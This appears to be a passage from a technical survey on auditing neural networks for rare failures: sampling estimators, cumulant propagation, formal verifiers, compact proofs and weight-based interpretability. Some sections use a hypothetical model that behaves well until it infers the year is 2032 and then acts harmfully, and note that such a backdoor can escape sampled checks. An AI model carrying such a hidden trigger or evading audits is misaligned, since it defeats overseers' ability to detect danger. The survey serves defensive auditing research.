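Both forms of importance sampling did better than extrapolation. The token-by-token form samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target's score. The other form takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. Wu and Hilton think this is why it did better on the larger models, which are harder to approximate by adding up the effects of separate tokens.

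Importance sampling probably performed best because it runs the actual network on actual inputs, and the networks were small enough to search. It assumes nothing about the shape of the activations' distribution, whereas QLD relies on an independence assumption. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its error levelled off above that of importance sampling. More runs would have removed the sampling error, so QLD's main problem was the independence assumption.

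But importance sampling had help in this comparison that an auditor wouldn't have. Both forms often failed to find any input that produced the target, so they estimated its probability as zero, which makes the loss infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to other target tokens' true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. With a version of this loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the two forms of importance sampling had average losses of 707 and 380 on the four-layer model, compared with 47 for QLD. They had also fixed a bug in QLD's code, and the size of the gap depends on how heavily the loss penalises an estimate of zero. Still, an auditor with no known answers to calibrate the estimate should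 be wary of importance sampling, because an estimate of zero could mean either that the event is extremely rare or that the search failed.

QLD tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a staged search through activations drawn from a fitted distribution, was less biased and had a loss of 28 on the same model. It took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, and it outperformed QLD less consistently once they excluded the targets whose true probabilities were most uncertain.

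Their method was also sensitive to the tail of the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. When they replaced the fitted distribution with a Gaussian, which has thinner tails, that share rose to 92%.

### Deducing the probability from the weights

Sometimes the probability of a failure is easy to estimate even though searching for an input that causes it is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the output as uniformly random, we can estimate the probability of each possible output as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

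*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a case more relevant to AI safety, in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, and then does something harmful. To trigger this by red teaming, testers would have to write documents that lead the model to infer that year, and inconsistencies in the documents may prevent it from doing so. An estimate from the weights would only need a distribution that includes some convincing documents, for example one in which the president's name and other details are filled in at random. The method could then detect that a certain combination of internal activations leads to harmful behaviour, without anyone finding a document that produces that combination.

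No method can do this for a large language model, but Wu and colleagues at ARC tested the idea on random networks with Gaussian inputs and four hidden layers of width 256. They used cumulant propagation up to the third order and replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

Cumulant propagation took about as many operations as N = 5,695 ordinary runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1/N, or about 1.8 in 10,000. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would have an error of about 1,000%, and would need about six million runs to reduce it to 30%. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every other method tested until the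 probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about two in 100 million. At still lower probabilities, no method was much better than answering zero.

Wu and colleagues also tried estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input from samples, then calculating the probability from those estimates. This method came second. It did worse without the third cumulant, which measures skewness, as the gamma example suggests it would. The advantage over ordinary sampling therefore comes partly from including skewness in the extrapolation and partly from calculating skewness more accurately than sampling does.

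These results come from 205 networks with random weights. Unlike a certified bound, the estimate can be much too low for a particular network without warning. The 2032 model would be a hard case, because its harmful behaviour depends on several internal conditions occurring together. Describing that combination may require higher-order cumulants than the method tracks.

### Three rare conditions

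ARC gives the example of a catastrophic output that requires three one-in-a-million conditions. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the output. Ordinary sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see the output once. ARC's calculation needs about three million runs, a million to estimate the probability of each condition.

Three million runs is the rough scale of the effort needed, but it is too few for a reliable estimate. A one-in-a-million condition has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million runs, so the chance that all three estimates are above zero is only about 25%. With 100 million runs per condition, the standard error is 10% for each estimate and about 17% for their product. That still takes about three billion times fewer runs than waiting for the output itself.

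The saving depends on the conditions being independent. In each row of the table below, every condition alone still has a probability of one in a million.

| How the conditions are related | Probability of all three |
|---|---|
| They never all occur together | 0 |
| They are independent | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| The second holds in 1% of cases where the first does, and the third in 1% of cases where both do | 10⁻¹⁰ |
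| One input in ten million has a feature that causes all three | About 10⁻⁷ |
| They always occur together | 10⁻⁶ |

In the third row, the first two conditions have a correlation of only 0.01, which would be negligible for most purposes, but the answer is 100 million times higher than under independence. The samples used to estimate the separate probabilities would probably not reveal the error in assuming independence. In three million runs, the first condition would occur about three times, and there is a 97% chance that the second would not occur with it in any of those runs.

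Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can say only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶, because all three can't occur together more often than any one of them does. To justify a much lower figure, we need evidence from the network and the input distribution that the conditions are close to independent.

Even correct evidence of independence applies only to the chosen distribution. Suppose the 2032 model checks the president's name and two other details. If testers fill in these details independently at random, the three checks may well be independent. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ may then be right, but a real document from 2032 would pass all three checks.

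## Proving a bound for every input in a region

An estimate made on one input distribution can be wrong when the distribution changes, as with the model that misbehaves on documents from 2032. A bound proved for every input in a region still holds if the distribution changes, as long as the inputs stay in that region.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from one photograph by at most 1/255 in each pixel, and the condition might be that "cat" keeps the highest score. The verifier proves the condition, finds an input in the set that violates it, or stops without an answer.

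### Intervals, straight lines and cases

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit from the limits in the previous layer. Suppose a unit computes 3a − 2b, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between −1 and 2. Its largest possible value is 5, when a is 1 and b is −1, and its smallest is −4, when a is 0 and b is 2. ReLU then replaces the negative limit with 0. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

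The resulting interval always contains the true range, but it can be much too wide. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose two ReLU units receive the same input x, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but each ReLU's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic only bounds the difference between −1 and 1. For the difference to reach 1, the first unit would have to receive x = 1 while the second received 0 or less. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores the fact that both receive the same x.

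Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = ½, the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by symmetry it is at least −½, so the interval is half as wide as before. With α = 0 or α = 1, the limit goes back to 1. The choice of slope matters enough that α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier in the contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent.

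No slope gives a limit below ½, because at x = 0 the lines allow one unit to output ½ while the other outputs 0. To tighten the limit, a verifier splits the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both units output 0. If x is at least 0, both output x, so they cancel. The linear method then gives exactly 0 in each case, while interval arithmetic would still give −1 to 1 in the second.

Two cases are enough here because both units switch on at the same point. In general, each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of combinations, so 50 such units have about 10¹⁵. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by using branch and bound. They split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit on and one with it off, and compute bounds for both. They discard any case that the bounds settle and split the others on another unit.

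### Why some networks defeat every known method

A small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, the condition "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), can be encoded as the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output adds up one such unit per condition, so it is 0 exactly when every condition holds. A second output rules out fractional inputs by adding up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs 0.

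This puzzle is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. If a verifier's running time grew only as a power of the network's size for every network, P would therefore equal NP. The competition includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, because the organisers know the answers in advance.

The problem remains hard in the worst case even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with one layer and one output. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving an upper limit on the output of such a network is hard for any full-dimensional input region, so choosing a smaller or simpler region doesn't help in the worst case.

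*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output is at least ½ everywhere is still hard for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. Plotting the output may not settle the question, because each extra layer can double the number of bends in the curve, so a deep network can have far more bends than any plot could show.

The difficulty comes from ReLU. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without ReLU, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The hardness results are also worst-case, so a verifier can still be fast on many networks that people train.

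### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with average time limits from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across groups of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, which uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved the condition in 544, though it also entered fewer groups of problems and ran without a graphics processor.

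The 94% is weak evidence about large models. The biggest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million weights, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed just a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Their designers had simplified them for verification, and the models classified only about 60% of images correctly. The regions were also small, since each pixel could change by at most 1/255.

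Verification can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network correctly classifies 85.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that changes of up to 2/255 per pixel could not alter the answer for 60.3% of images, and it timed out on another 14.3%. The network is therefore both correct and robust to such changes on between 60.3% and 74.6% of the images.

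Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-place tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof is hard to catch unless another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the answer, so one group of problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

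### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied a verifier to circuit discovery in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Like ACDC, their search tries removing one component at a time and keeps it if the circuit fails a test without it. They ran the search with two tests. The sampled test checks that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's on some inputs. The certified test uses α,β-CROWN to prove this for every input in a small neighbourhood of those inputs.

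The certified test joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then bounds the difference between the two outputs. A circuit shares many units with the full network, so a method that ignores this connection would greatly overestimate the difference. The simplest example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero, although bounding each term separately can give a nonzero bound.

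The table gives averages over about 100 circuits per dataset. Components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. A convolutional filter detects one pattern across an image. "Robust" means the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood.

| Dataset | Sampled: time | Sampled: components | Sampled: robust | Certified: time | Certified: components | Certified: robust |
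|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

The 100% follows from the design, because the search never accepts a removal that the verifier can't certify. The more informative result is how often the sampled circuits failed on inputs nearly identical to the ones used to find them. Fixing this took only 2% to 26% more components, but thousands of times as much computation. The sampled search stopped after a fraction of a second, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do if it spent fifty minutes looking for inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree.

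In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the input fixed and let the removed components take any values that inputs from a surrounding region could produce. They compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to their mean.

| Dataset | Zero: components, robust | Mean: components, robust | Certified: components, robust | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
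| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 100% | 176 s |

The searches with zeros and means took at most 0.3 seconds on average. The certified circuits for MNIST were smaller than the others, despite having to pass a test over a whole region. This may be because zeros are unlike the values the network normally computes, so replacing a component with zeros can disturb the output even when the component hardly matters.

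These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. If each pixel may change by up to 1/255, as in the competition's vision-transformer problems, the neighbourhood of one 32 × 32 colour photograph contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ digital images. That is far too many to test individually, though they all look the same to a person. A second photograph of the same cat would almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhood, and the certified circuit may disagree with the network on it. Testing a claim about cat photographs in general therefore still requires a sample of them.

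A certified circuit can be larger than necessary. Suppose a network's output is the XOR of three components with values x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the output to x₂ XOR x₁, and removing x₂ changes it to 0. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps all three, although the x₂ component alone gives the same output.

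Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, the search ends with a circuit from which no part can be removed without making it fail. A completely different circuit might still be smaller. They also show that certifying both kinds of robustness together, over suitably chosen regions, meets this condition.

### Proofs about every possible input

If a task is simple enough, the region can include every possible input. In 2024, Gross and colleagues took this approach to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of their 151 small transformers, which pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof combines a program that computes a bound from the weights with a written argument that the bound is valid for any weights. They measure the length of a proof by the number of operations the program needs.

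The longest of the 102 proof strategies runs the model on all 17 million lists. The others use knowledge of how the model works. Its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention, so the largest usually dominates.

The second-longest strategy, the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To prove that the model is right on the list 50, 12, 31, 7, it is enough to check simpler lists that contain the maximum (50), the last number (7) and only one of the other two. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the list is. The 100 shorter strategies save more work by bounding parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for how those parts combine.

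The table compares two of these proofs with running every input and with running a random sample. It also covers models that pick the largest of twenty numbers. Gross and colleagues estimated the amount of computation the proofs require. The figure for the random sample is based on calculating the model's matrix products once and reusing them, as the cubic proof does, which leaves about 600 operations for each list of four numbers.

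| Method | Accuracy, four numbers | Operations | Accuracy, twenty numbers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 0.9992 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Infeasible | 4 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Cubic proof | at least 0.953 | 3 × 10⁷ | at least 0.884 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| A shorter proof | at least 0.702 | 2 × 10⁶ | at least 0.561 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 18,445 random lists | about 0.999 | 1 × 10⁷ | about 0.995 | 5 × 10⁷ |

Sampling is the best method for measuring average accuracy on random lists. It takes fewer operations than the cubic proof, and its standard error is well under 0.001 at an accuracy this high. Gross and colleagues used a form of sampling to estimate the true accuracy on lists of twenty numbers, because running the model on every list would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

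Because the proofs bound the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, an analyst can also reweight the groups to get a valid bound for a different distribution. A sample of random lists would give little information about the accuracy for a user who only submits lists whose two largest numbers are nearly equal.

A proof also tests an explanation. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description better. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross says the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way of measuring how well people understand them. If an AI system produces the explanations, a short proof with a tight bound is harder to fake than a plausible label. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs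 to grade mechanistic explanations, whatever method produced them.

### How small errors accumulate

Shorter proofs give looser bounds largely because of small effects that have no known pattern. Suppose 100 components each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a score. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1 in size. But a proof that uses only the size of each contribution has to allow for a total of 10. The worst case grows in proportion to the number of components, while the typical case grows only with its square root.

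Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer model. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in it, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only that pattern introduces a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for how the leftover parts combine, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

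They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, which takes more operations but is feasible in a small model. In deeper networks, nonlinear functions sit between the matrices. Gross told Filan that a proof then has to cover all the ways these functions might interact, which can amount to running the network on every input.

An effect that is unimportant in practice can still make a proof fail. Switching off the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position in the list changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. An ordinary circuit analysis would leave that part out, but a proof for the intact model has to bound its effect on every list.

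In the 2025 interview, Gross described projects that might help. One fine-tunes networks to suppress the noise. Another uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. The proof would start by assuming that the crosscoder describes the network perfectly, then bound the error in that assumption one feature at a time, including how pairs of features interact. This takes roughly one run of the network per pair, or about half a billion runs for a dictionary of 32,768 features. That could still take less computation than checking every text in a very large dataset, but Gross was describing work in progress and gave no bounds for a real language model.

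### Proof or estimate

ARC supported the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains, a proof has to account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, even incidentally. Ruling out such interactions means proving that no hidden pattern exists, which mathematicians often can't do even for simple objects. For example, they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but a proof was considered out of reach when ARC wrote.

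ARC's alternative is a mechanistic estimate. For the 100 contributions of 0.1, it would predict a total of around 1 instead of allowing for 10. ARC tried this on the model that finds the largest number, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

The main objection to estimates is that they can fail without warning. Suppose ten units all compute ReLU(x), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and something bad happens if their sum exceeds 9. An analyst who hasn't noticed that the units are identical might treat them as independent and calculate a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. The true probability is 1 in 20, because the sum exceeds 9 whenever x is above 0.9. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 10 for the sum, which is crude but correctly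 includes values above 9.

ARC accepts that its estimates are open to revision, and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. It proposes "surprise accounting" to measure how much remains unexplained. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. If TRUE and FALSE were equally likely for each combination, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

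Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. This raises the expected share of TRUE outputs to three quarters, which reduces the total to about 107 bits. A full comparison of the gates shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE. That explanation takes 23 bits and fully determines the outputs.

The 107 bits are a strong hint that the analyst has missed something. But to calculate them, the analyst has to know that the output is always TRUE, and here the analyst learns that by running the circuit. If a failure is too rare to observe, the analyst may have no such evidence. A thousand safe runs on ordinary inputs would be consistent with an estimate of 3 in 10 billion, especially if those inputs never take x above 0.9.

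ARC plans to catch such connections by recording structure as it forms during training. If that fails, a proof that covers the worst case would be valuable, but the bounds available for large models are usually too loose to use.

Gross suggests combining the approaches by proving what can be proved about the structured parts of a network and using estimates or sampling for the rest. For example, an analyst could calculate a random selection of entries in a large matrix product instead of all of them. Because the analyst picks the entries at random, the usual sampling statistics apply even if an attacker chose the weights beforehand. But sampling bounds the average size of the entries much better than it bounds the largest one. If one entry in a million is dangerously large, a random check of a thousand entries has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

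## Applying weight analysis to language models

A standard language model alternates between matrix multiplications, whose effect can be calculated exactly from the weights, and steps whose effect depends on the input. A single attention head contains few input-dependent steps, so its weights are the easiest to analyse.

### What one attention head's weights determine

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, using a table of weights called the embedding matrix, W_E. Attention heads and MLP layers take this vector as input and add their outputs to it. A final matrix, W_U, converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

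Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separated each head's weights into two products. The query–key (QK) product determines how strongly the head attends from the current token to an earlier one. The output–value (OV) product determines what the head adds when it attends to that earlier token. For a head in the first layer, we can turn each product into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

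QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Suppose "keep" appears earlier in a text and the current token is "in". The QK table contains the attention score from "in" to "keep", and the OV table contains how much attending to "keep" raises the score for "mind".

Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for large entries in small models that had attention heads but no MLP layers. The tables explained an error that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. If a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote the incorrect "keep … in bay", because one table determines how much attention "keep" receives and another determines its effect on the next token.

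GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each table has 50,257² entries, or about 2.5 billion. At four bytes per entry, a table takes up 10 gigabytes. But each head works with vectors of only 64 numbers, so the OV table is the product of a 50,257 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,257 matrix. Together, these two matrices have 6.4 million entries and take up 26 megabytes. Computing any entry of the full table from them takes only 64 multiplications.

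The small factors also let us find the full table's nonzero eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue in the OV table means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, which suggests that the head copies tokens. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. But positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. A table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own score.

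A similar shortcut caused a mistake in the original paper. AB and BA can have different sums of squared entries, but the researchers' software treated the sums as equal when measuring how strongly heads in different layers were connected. As a result, one diagram left out several connections, which a later correction added.

Even a correct table may be too large to understand. Elhage and colleagues compare their knowledge of a one-layer model to knowing every weight in a giant linear regression. They also warn against reading entries in isolation. A head's weight for a token may be zero only because another head already handles that token.

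### Steps that depend on the input

Softmax converts a head's attention scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the tokens the head can attend to. The share for "keep" therefore depends on the rest of the text. If "keep" has a score of 3 and 99 other tokens have a score of 0, "keep" gets 17% of the attention. If one of the other tokens has a score of 5 instead, the share falls to 7.5%. If the OV table lists a value of 4 for the effect of "keep" on "mind", the head adds 0.67 to the score for "mind" in the first text and 0.30 in the second.

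One way around this is to run the model on a text, record the attention shares, and hold them fixed. In a model without MLP layers or normalisation, the next-token scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so we can divide each score exactly among the tokens and heads. But this breakdown applies only to that text and doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

Most transformers also normalise the vector before each layer. They subtract the mean of its entries, divide by their standard deviation, and rescale the result. We can merge the subtraction and the rescaling into neighbouring weights, but not the division, because the standard deviation varies with the token and the text. The division scales a layer's whole input at a given token by the same factor. This preserves the relative sizes of contributions within that layer, but makes contributions that pass through different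 layers hard to compare.

MLP layers are the largest obstacle, because the effect of a weight depends on which units are active. In ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1, changing a affects the output only if b is 1. The smoother activation functions in current models cause the same problem.

| Part of the model | What the weights determine exactly | What depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
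| QK product, first layer | The attention score for each pair of tokens | The share of attention after softmax |
| OV product, first layer | The direct effect of each token on the next-token scores, per unit of attention | How much attention the token receives |
| Normalisation | The subtraction of the mean and the rescaling | The division by the standard deviation |
| MLP layer | What each unit reads and what it adds when active | How active each unit is |

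Heads in later layers read what earlier heads have added, so analyzing them requires combining the weights of both. Elhage and colleagues studied one example, the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Given "Ann Lee met Tom. Ann", it predicts "Lee". A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the vector for "Lee" records that "Ann" came before. A head in the second layer then attends to the token preceded by "Ann", which is "Lee", and copies it.

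The product of the first head's output weights and the second head's key weights shows that the second head can read what the first writes. To tell whether the heads use this connection on ordinary text, we also need to know where they attend. A full description of a deep model would have to cover every such path, including those through MLP layers.

### Connecting learned features through weights

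To get past the MLP layers, researchers often combine sampled activations with weights. They replace each layer with a transcoder, whose sparse features they learn from activations, and then calculate the connections between features from the transcoders' weights. If feature i writes to the direction dᵢ and a later feature j reads from the direction eⱼ, the direct contribution is

contribution of i to j = aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

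Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i and depends on the input. The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ, often called a virtual weight, is the same for every input. Contributions through an attention head also include the head's OV product and its share of attention.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this separation to make circuits less dependent on the chosen prompts. Suppose patching one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. The virtual weights give the direct effect of both kinds of surname on the later feature for every prompt, although other contributions may cancel it.

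But the features are learned from data and can change with the training set and the random seed. A transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the original layer, so a virtual weight that is exact for the replacement model may not accurately describe the original model.

Some large virtual weights also have no useful function. Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart, which gives any two a dot product of −½. A later unit that detects feature A by reading its direction receives 1 from A and −½ from B. If B occurs alone, ReLU turns the −½ into 0, so the connection from B does no harm. If A and B occurred together, the unit would receive only ½. But if they never do, the connection doesn't increase the loss, so training can leave it in place.

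Researchers call such connections interference weights. They are common because a language model has many more features than dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls them a central issue in describing a model's behaviour in general instead of on one prompt.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of an interference weight in a one-layer transformer. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the next-token scores raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only worsen the model's predictions on that data, but other contributions to the scores usually outweigh it.

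Another feature was active on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from a token's position in the text. Those weights had little effect on when the feature was active, because contributions through attention almost exactly cancelled the differences between positions. For a feature that detects Chinese text, however, the largest weights pointed to sensible next tokens. The size of a virtual weight is therefore a somewhat useful but unreliable guide to its importance.

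To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens of data. Ranking the weights by this estimate moved "utions" far down the list and plausible capital-letter continuations up.

Writing out all the connections turned the model's 2.9 million weights into 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but still left about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would make the description shorter, but they had not found any.

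The analysis used much more data than readers might expect from the phrase "reading the weights." The transformer was trained on about 98 million tokens. The transcoder needed about 1.6 billion sampled activations, and the ranking used more than five times as many tokens as the transformer's training.

The ranking can also miss important connections that the sampled text doesn't exercise. If a backdoor never activates on that text, its connections will look as unimportant as interference. A simpler correction multiplies each virtual weight by how strongly the earlier feature is active when the later one is. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the correction reduces an important connection to zero.

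### Describing single weights by when they matter

Another approach is to train the model so that its original weights are easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights have simple descriptions. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and put each one through these steps:

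1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which writes a short program to recognise similar ones. Collect 100 such programs.
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where the program's condition holds, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. This share is the recovery.
4. Do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the condition does not hold. The share that returns is the inverse.
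5. Score each program by the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and keep the best.

A weight counted as interpretable if its best program scored at least 0.75 and its condition held in no more than half of all places. A condition that holds at random in 40% of places would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would score 0.4. For one weight in a model of Python code, the program checked only for the words "import" and "from", and had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

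A program might reflect a quirk of the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one on new text from the same source. Their strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to be high enough and clearly distinguishable from noise. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
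| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of these results. The strict figures of 9.6% and 15.0% are the safest to quote. Among weights whose removal strongly affected the loss, the share was 20 to 30% in the sparse models and 0 to 3% in the dense ones.

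The comparison between the two story models is the most informative, since they had the same architecture and training text. However, the gap partly reflects what the test can detect, because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise can hide a real pattern. The sample from Pythia-70m contained no high-impact weights. The results also depend on which language model writes the programs. Switching between four of them changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates.

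Describing weights can reveal more than describing a unit's activations. One unit in the Python model appeared to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights had different roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. However, the descriptions rarely used more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A program could also fail because it had too little context. One weight discourages the model from closing a quotation too early, and no program that used only the current token could describe it. The best of these scored −0.98, but access to the previous eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

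This method studies weights, but all its evidence comes from running the model on samples. Its descriptions may therefore fail on other kinds of text, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test. They also note that a description covers when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Sparse training also has drawbacks. According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. Drori later found that small, readable circuits in such models can still misrepresent how the model works.

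### Training polynomial transformers

A more radical option is to replace the parts that block exact calculation. Bilinear layers can take the place of the usual MLP layers. For attention, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues drop softmax and multiply two sets of attention scores:

attention from token s to token t = (q₁ₛ · k₁ₜ)(q₂ₛ · k₂ₜ)

The queries q and keys k are linear functions of the tokens' vectors, so the whole expression is a polynomial. Normalisation still has to be removed or handled separately.

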